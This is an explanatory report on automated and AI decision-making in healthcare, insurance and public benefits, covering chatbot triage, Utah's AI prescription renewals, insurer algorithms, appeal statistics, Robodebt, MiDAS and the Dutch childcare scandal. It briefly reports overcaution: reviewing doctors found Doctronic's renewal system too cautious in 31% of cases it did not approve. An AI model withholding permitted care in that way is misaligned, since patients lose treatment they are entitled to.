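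A patient who consults a chatbot at home sees every word of the exchange, but may still come away with the wrong answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

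When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

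The transcripts show that knowledge was lost when people left out important symptoms, or when a model mentioned the right condition among several and they did not pick it. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a script. Developers have since replaced all three models, and a model that asks better questions could close much of the gap. But a high score on medical questions would not prove that a new model had closed it, since the three earlier models also did well on their own and did worse when members of the public used them.

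### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In Utah, AI can renew prescriptions as well as give advice. Doctronic, a New York company, runs the system and charges $4 per renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the agreement is not a draft, and the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It then sends a renewal to her pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. About 190 drugs were originally eligible, including antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

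In the pilot's first phase, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, they check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would sample only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, so patients may not get the version that was signed. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

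Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. Overall, at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 100 requests, the system would approve 72, and both doctors would have held back about two of those. Doctors thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it did not approve.

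These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate the system's performance. The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Both doctors also relied on what the AI had collected, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist, unlike the system, can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The American College of Physicians adds that doctors sometimes discover that a patient is getting worse when the patient requests a refill.

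Doctronic answers that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the system may ask patients more questions than they would otherwise be asked. Without the system, a patient who cannot reach a doctor may run out of medicine, and a fair test would count that harm too. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had heard of no serious safety incident after about three months, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either.

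Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, a change that a patient would not see. The company has a legitimate reason to do this, because its doctors have complained that the system is too cautious. It also has a financial reason, because it charges for each renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

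A patient using Doctronic receives more information than most. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and how to complain to the state. She can ask for a human doctor at any point. Doctronic may not sell her data or use it for advertising, and the system logs every step of its decision. But the agreement exempts the AI from a state rule requiring telehealth providers to give patients access to their medical records, so she may have to rely on federal law to see hers.

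The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic if the system harms them, and Becker's reports that the company's malpractice insurance covers the AI. But Utah will not take disciplinary action against Doctronic for practising without a licence while the company keeps to the terms, or against a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. Once doctors stop checking every case, a patient could therefore find a doctor's name on a prescription that no doctor has read.

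The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect. In April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused, mainly because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but the board was concerned about what would happen after it.

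The state later removed two drugs from the list but kept the pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026, the state also let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. These prescriptions also carry a clinician's name. This time the company met the board beforehand, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

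### What clinics have to disclose

Outside such pilots, what a patient learns depends on the state she lives in. Since January 2025, a California law, AB 3030, has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health to include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. They can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

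That exemption depends on reviewers catching mistakes. In a simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and in California those messages would not have needed an AI label.

Texas requires disclosure at more points in the consultation. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI in diagnosis have had to tell patients and review the records it creates. A second law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the date they first provide that service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A clinic could probably comply with a sentence in the forms that new patients sign. The woman with the cough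 would then know that her clinic uses AI, but not whether it had ranked her message or read her X-ray. Neither state's law requires the clinic to say who paid for a tool, so a notice would not have revealed that an opioid maker had paid for Practice Fusion's alert.

Researchers have mostly studied how disclosure affects trust. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed more than 2,000 people the same medical advice but varied the stated source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. Joanna Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 patients, who slightly preferred replies drafted by AI to those written by humans but were slightly less satisfied when told AI was the author.

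In both experiments, the label lowered people's opinion of the advice whatever its quality, so it did not help them tell good advice from bad. Patients may still want to know that AI was used, and a label gives them a reason to ask for a human. To judge her care, the woman with the cough would need more specific information, such as how often the program that read her X-ray misses a tumour at that hospital, and many hospitals have never measured that.

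## How do insurers use algorithms to decide claims, and what do appeals reveal?

The woman with the cough may need prior authorisation from her insurer before a hospital will scan her chest. If the insurer refuses, she will usually have to wait or go without the scan. During a long stay, insurers also carry out continued-stay reviews to decide whether to keep paying, as UnitedHealthcare did with Gene Lokken. If the insurer stops paying, the patient has to leave or pay for the rest of the stay. An insurer can also refuse to pay the bill after treatment.

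The insurer has discretion before anyone opens a patient's file. It chooses which services need approval, what evidence doctors must send, when to review a stay and whether to hire a contractor to do the work. A Medicare Advantage insurer saves money by refusing care, but it generally has to pay the hospital bill if a patient leaves a nursing facility too early and falls.

An insurer's denial rate is a poor guide to how it uses this discretion, because the number of requests per member also varies. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows that among the large insurers, UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate, at 12.8%, and Elevance had the lowest, at 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance received 3.0, which works out to about 13 denials per 100 members at both companies. Centene, with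 2.9 requests per member and a denial rate of 12.3%, denied about 36 requests per 100 members.

### What the two sides say about nH Predict

Both sides in the Lokken case agree that nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. The two sides disagree about how the company uses the length-of-stay estimate.

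The plaintiffs allege that payment stops when the program predicts it should. Their claim about the 1% target rests partly on reporting by the news site STAT. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so such a target could only work as an average over many patients. Staff who let one patient stay longer would then need another to leave sooner. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs nH Predict, set this target for 2023. Lokken lost his coverage in July 2022, so proving that the target existed would not show what happened to him.

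UnitedHealth says that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff) can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. These doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict.

However, UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, though the coordinators make the final choice. The program could therefore influence a stay even if no doctor looks at its output. A patient whose next review falls on day 15 could lose her coverage then, while a similar patient reviewed on day 25 would probably keep hers for longer. Both sides could be partly right, since doctors may sign every denial while the projection affects which files reach them and when. An investigator could test this by checking whether denials cluster around the projected discharge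 dates even for patients whose notes show slow recovery.

### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims proceed (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs, none of whom had completed Medicare's appeals process, could not sue until they did. A patient whose stay the insurer cuts short appeals first to an independent review organisation, then to the same organisation again, then to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

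Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process because, on their account, they never could have finished it. They allege that UnitedHealth answers a successful appeal with a new denial, and pays the few claims that get close to the last stage so that no case becomes ready for court. Dale Tetzloff's experience fits the first allegation. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports that after he had a stroke in October 2022, his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 20. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer stopped paying again after 40 days. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Tunheim did not find that UnitedHealth had obstructed anyone.

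The other five claims failed because the Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that federal standards cover, including how plans decide what to pay for. The plaintiffs therefore can't ask a jury to decide under state insurance law whether using nH Predict was reasonable. They can argue only that UnitedHealth broke its written promises about who makes coverage decisions. Patients might have no claim against an insurer that never made such promises.

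The magistrate judge's order of March 2026 also required UnitedHealth to say who sat on its AI Review Board and what savings it had expected from buying naviHealth, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised human review and did not get it. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs opposed this in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), arguing that the request came more than a year after the deadline. The expert reports and the request to represent all affected members were still to come then, and no court had decided whether nH Predict determined anybody's coverage.

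Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces similar allegations about nH Predict, including the 1% target, in a separate *Complaint* (2023).

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a simpler system that Cigna uses on bills after treatment. It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or procedure billed. If it is not, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can reject it together with many others. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

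Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helps pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment. This differs from the Lokken case, where the insurer decided while the patient still needed care. But after a denial, a patient may still owe money she did not expect to pay, and may avoid the same test next year.

Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little to that patient. Cigna's staff exercised most of the discretion when they wrote the list. An outside doctor could check the list for missing diagnoses much more easily than they could work out why a statistical model gave a patient 17 days.

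Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had promised them a doctor's judgement of medical necessity but rejected their claims in batches. Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent 3 million members, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Few people would hire a lawyer over one laboratory bill. Many of the rejected claims may have been for tests that the plan did not cover, so 3 million is not a count of wrong denials.

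### A burglary claim and three handbags

Property insurers also use software to handle claims, and customers may not know whether a program or a person flagged their claim as suspicious. National Law Review describes a lawsuit by two people who lived together and were burgled in 2024 and, at a different address, in 2025. Their insurer, Lemonade, paid the first time. After the second burglary they claimed for more than 90 items, including three designer handbags that they had already claimed for in 2024. Lemonade treated this as a material misrepresentation and refused to pay anything under either policy.

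The policyholders say that they mixed up their receipts and that Lemonade never gave them a chance to explain. They do not allege that AI made the decision, though Lemonade automated about 55% of its claims as of 2025. Software is well suited to finding a receipt that someone has used twice, but deciding whether the customer is dishonest or disorganised takes a conversation, which can't happen if the insurer refuses the claim as soon as it finds a match.

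The two policyholders have an advantage over the Lokken family because the Medicare Act does not block their state-law claims. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* advise policyholders to ask for an AI system's training data, since software designed to optimise payouts may support a bad-faith claim against the insurer.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

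The plaintiffs in the Lokken case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They infer this from an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. The inference fails because most people who are denied never appeal.

The national figures for 2023 show the problem. Private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the ones they looked at again, according to the American Hospital Association's *KFF* (2025). Let u be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong is

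(0.117 × 0.817) + 0.883u = 0.096 + 0.883u.

The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all unappealed denials were correct, to 97.9%, if all of them were wrong. Appeals data alone can't narrow that range.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 97.9% |
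| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The latest national figures, for 2024, are almost the same as those for 2023, although the number of denials rose to 4.1 million.

The Lokken plaintiffs add in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they take this figure from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace insurance, not Medicare. If both of their figures were right, appeals would have shown that 0.18% of denials were wrong and would reveal nothing about the 99.8% that weren't appealed. Reversals also don't directly measure the program's accuracy, which would require comparing the days it projected with the days patients turned out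 to need.

The lower limits in the table may be too high. KFF notes that an insurer may overturn a denial because the doctor has sent a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The upper limits may be too low, because in Medicare Advantage the insurer itself decides the first appeal, and some of the denials it upholds may also be wrong.

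A better method is to have independent reviewers check a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this for 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and reported in April 2022 that 13% of the prior authorisation requests they denied met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from one week in June 2019, so it doesn't show how accurate decisions are now or how many nursing facility denials are wrong. But it suggests that unappealed denials are correct far more often than appealed ones. At the same rate, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong, which is more than the number of appeals.

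### Why few appeals weaken the check

An insurer that loses an appeal usually has to pay only what it already owed. For example, if an insurer wrongly refuses 100 nursing stays that would have cost $10,000 each, and 18 patients appeal and win, it pays $180,000 and keeps $820,000. A regulator's fine or the cost of treating patients who get worse could reduce that gain, but the appeals alone would leave the refusals profitable.

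The experiments on credence goods found that liability protected clients well when it was certain. Appeals are a form of liability, but they protect only people who file them, and a patient recovering from a stroke may be less able to file one than someone disputing a dental bill. Delay also makes winning less valuable, because the patient may have gone home without the therapy by the time the insurer reverses its decision.

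Appeal rates vary so much between companies that their reversal rates are hard to compare. KFF reports that patients appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials, compared with 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser may make better decisions, but it also runs its own hospitals and works with its own medical group, so its doctors may seldom ask for something the insurer will refuse.

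### What inspectors found in care after hospital

According to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), the HHS inspector general found that 19 companies covering about 86% of Medicare Advantage members denied 12% of requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024. The denial rate was 40% for people who already lived in nursing homes and needed more skilled care.

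naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors, and insurers later overturned 97% of its denials that patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered presents this as evidence about the algorithm. But UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the month that the inspectors studied. If that is true, people made these decisions without the program. The statement comes from a declaration in the Lokken case that no court has yet tested.

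naviHealth refused far more requests for two other kinds of care, long-term acute care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. Its denial rates there were 73% and 68%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict for either. Unless the company is wrong about its own practice, banning the program would leave these refusals untouched, because they must come from the criteria, the reviewers or the incentives they work under.

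Appeals succeeded much less often in these settings. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* shows that insurers overturned 36% of the denials for long-term hospitals and 43% of those for rehabilitation. The rate for nursing facilities was 95%, which suggests that insurers do not simply give in to anyone who appeals. The gap makes the nursing facility denials look unusually hard to defend, though missing paperwork could explain some of it.

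### WISeR and the vendors' share of savings

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for very few services, but its WISeR pilot extends the requirement to more of them in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The technology companies that review the requests receive a share of the spending they prevent. This is a conflict of interest, because a company earns more when Medicare pays for less, whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

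The federal agency that runs Medicare says it leaves refusals to clinicians and adjusts these payments for the quality of each company's work. Doctors can also resubmit a rejected request. These safeguards would help if the quality measures caught wrong refusals, but a measure based on successful appeals would miss most of them, for the reasons above.

The early results are poor, though they come mainly from critics. HEALTH CARE un-covered published a summary of a white paper by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, which wants to end the pilot. The summary says that one contractor in Washington approved 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March 2026. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes approved about 77% of requests in 2024. The summary also describes delays and backlogs in all six states, with some patients waiting in pain.

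The low rate does not show that the contractor was wrong in more than half of cases. Medicare chose services it considered vulnerable to fraud or abuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds, so a competent reviewer should refuse more of them. Doctors new to the process may also have sent incomplete requests. An earlier programme for ambulance journeys saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF, and Medicare expanded it only after finding that it had maintained patients' access to care. WISeR needs the same kind of evaluation, and it should cover what happened to patients whose doctors gave up.

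The Electronic Frontier Foundation has obtained some of the records it sought, which show that the data company Palantir is one of four companies in the group behind the Arizona contractor, Zyter. A patient in Arizona could not have learned this from a refusal.

### The case for faster approval

Automation can help patients most by approving requests quickly. Insurers approved more than 90% of Medicare Advantage requests in full in 2024, and a patient whose request plainly meets the criteria gains nothing by waiting for a nurse to read it. In California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*, a spokesman for CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, said it approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours and many of them instantly.

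The same article reports that CVS Health denied more than 10% of its Medicare Advantage requests in 2024. That figure and the 95% can't describe the same requests, so either "eligible" must exclude some requests or the 95% must include other kinds of insurance. A fair measure of speed would count every request, including those the insurer sent back for more information.

Letting software approve requests but never deny them removes the most obvious danger, automated denial, but the insurer still decides how easily the software approves. If the insurer tightens the criteria, more requests go to human reviewers and patients wait longer, even though the software has denied nothing. Reviewers may also come to assume that something is wrong with any request the software did not approve.

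Patients could use the same technology to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that could write requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals, though the filings do not show that anyone uses it. If a doctor's office could appeal every doubtful denial at almost no cost, a low appeal rate would no longer be the main weakness of appeals as a check on insurers. But an appeal reviewed by the insurer's own software would be a weaker check than one decided by an independent body.

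### Rules on automated denials

Medicare's rules require private plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. Since 2024, plans have also had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where fully established. In February 2024 the agency told plans that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. The Lokken plaintiffs allege almost exactly what this guidance prohibits.

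California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to health insurers that the state regulates. An AI tool may not base its decision solely on data about groups of patients, and only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Arizona's wording is better aimed at a system like PxDx, because a doctor who rejects a batch of claims with one click has formally made the decision. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review. (A later section covers research on people who approve a machine's recommendations in bulk.)

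The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. It covers all types of insurance. Insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, test them for errors and bias, and supervise the vendors that supply them. Regulators can ask to see the records, but the bulletin gives policyholders no new rights.

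State rules also have gaps. Federal law exempts employers that pay for their workers' care directly from these rules, and by Judge Tunheim's reasoning the rules would probably not bind Medicare Advantage plans either. Medicare Advantage members depend mostly on the federal agency to enforce its own rules.

There is little evidence that any of these rules has changed what insurers decide. Medicare Advantage plans denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the first year the stricter coverage criteria applied. The rise does not prove that the criteria failed, since the mix of requests may have changed. UnitedHealth says it stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, which fits the timing of the new Medicare rules, but it has not said that the rules were the reason.

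The data that insurers had to report for those years are too coarse to answer the question, because they give totals for each contract without separating requests for wheelchairs from requests for nursing stays or showing which contractor decided. Medicare is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The inspector general has recommended that Medicare collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. To learn whether algorithms make a difference, Medicare would also have to ask whether a program scored the request and what it recommended.

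## What happens when public agencies automate decisions about benefits?

A benefit claimant usually has to deal with one agency, while someone who dislikes how her insurer handles claims can often change plans the following year. The agency also has powers that insurers lack, such as keeping a tax refund to cover a debt.

An agency must apply the law correctly to everyone and protect public money, whether or not the state is a fiduciary for its people, as some legal theorists argue. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, a rate of 3.3%, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026). Staff could never check every claim by hand, so agencies have good reason to automate.

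### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering benefit overpayments that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had under-reported their wages while claiming benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, so the department took each person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it equally across 26 fortnights (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). If that average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department inferred that it had overpaid them.

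Take an invented casual worker and invented benefit rates. Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a packing shed for 13 fortnights, then loses the job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earns nothing. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. On that income her benefit would have been

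600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200.

The department had paid her A$600, so it would claim back A$400 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,200. She owes nothing.

Suppose Ben earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hid his wages in the 13 when he claimed benefit. He has the same annual income as Anna and filed the same reports, but he does owe A$5,200. Annual income therefore can't be used to tell which of them owes money. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was especially unsuited to students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

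The mismatch might still have justified asking Anna's employer for payroll records, but the department told people to explain the difference themselves and decided that they owed the money if they failed to. The scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. A casual worker quoted in a Senate committee text, which barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces, never knew in advance what she would earn. She says staff told her to guess, and that her payslips "didn't change a thing" when the debt arrived.

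The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to Justice Jonathan Beach in *Federal Court of Australia's Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, including by deducting money from later benefits and taking it from bank accounts.

### How it lasted four years

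In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The law required officials to consider what a person actually earned or received in a fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

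Claimants then won many cases at the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. Each win could cancel one person's debt, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Insurance appeals have the same weakness. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and making sure senior officials see them.

Monitoring by a public watchdog failed too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people, and did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because key admissions they made are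 inadmissible in a criminal trial.

The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the government later cancelled the debts and promised refunds. A class action settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, some of which suggested officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. These documents led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026.

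Compensation makes up A$475 million of that sum, and about 125,000 people have registered for it. Those who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 or submit evidence for a larger award, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

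### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan automated fraud accusations as well as debt claims like those made under Robodebt. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. In a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, claimants alleged that when records did not match, the system sent a questionnaire and treated a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding.

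Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish. A claimant may have misread a form, or her employer may have reported wages in a different week. In 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to changes that point to both kinds of problem, including clearer forms and wage records that can be matched to a particular week. It also agreed to send fraud notices by post as well as email, and to keep delaying collection while a claimant appeals (State of Michigan, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017).

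Michigan acknowledged that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the fraud findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. These figures come from the state's own review of past cases, so they don't have the selection problem that makes successful insurance appeals hard to interpret. A lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 findings to be reversed. If he was right, thousands of findings that involved staff were also false.

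Claimants sued in 2015, in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, after the state had seized wages and tax refunds. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, who will get back more than the state took. But the agency had first estimated that the automatic findings affected upwards of 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Rulings by the state's supreme court had limited whom the lawyers could represent. (A later section deals with suing the state.)

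The same Michigan agency also made the opposite mistake, paying billions of dollars to people committing fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The agency still needed good checks after it stopped making automatic accusations.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model to choose which applications to investigate. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), when an application received a high score, the authority suspended the parent's payments and an official who could not see the reasons for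 the score investigated the case. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the authority often refused to tell them.

Much of the harm came from the penalties. The authority could demand back everything it had paid if a signature was missing or a parent was late paying her own share of the cost. Suppose that childcare costs €20,000 a year. A low-income parent could receive 96% of that, or €19,200, and pay the remaining €800 herself. If she paid the €800 late, she could have to repay the full €19,200. A high-income parent who received 33.3% would have to repay about €6,700 for the same mistake.

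If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. She then lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had a conflict of interest, because it had to recover enough money through its new fraud checks to cover their cost.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and led the government to resign in January 2021. The Dutch privacy regulator found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons observed that taxpayers fund the authority and the fine goes back into the national budget, so it is unclear whom the fine punished. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator warned that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms,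 according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Were these failures of AI?

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used machine learning. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and MiDAS applied preset rules to records that did not match. The Dutch risk model did learn from data, but the rules for reclaiming whole sums and presuming bad faith above €3,000 were not learned, and they would have been just as harsh if officials had picked the same parents by hand.

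Much of this lesson also applies to AI. A machine-learning model could not work out Anna's fortnightly wages from her annual income. It might estimate how likely she was to have hidden earnings, and that estimate would help an official decide whose payroll records to request, but it would not prove that she owed anything. A better model also would not help someone who never received the letter and whose silence the agency treated as an admission.

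Anyone with Anna's payslips and a calculator could show that Robodebt was wrong about her, and the same reasoning would apply to other casual workers. But a parent with a high risk score could not have shown that the Dutch model was biased, even if she had known her score, because that requires the results for thousands of people, broken down by group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare affair when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out age, gender, nationality and postcode. Its design showed how each characteristic affected the score. The city consulted outside experts, listed the model on a public register, and tested it on earlier applications without affecting the applicants. It also measured bias in its caseworkers'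 decisions, which few agencies do before they automate.

The city later ran tests on its data for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative news organisation Lighthouse Reports. The table shows how the original model treated two groups.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
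| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

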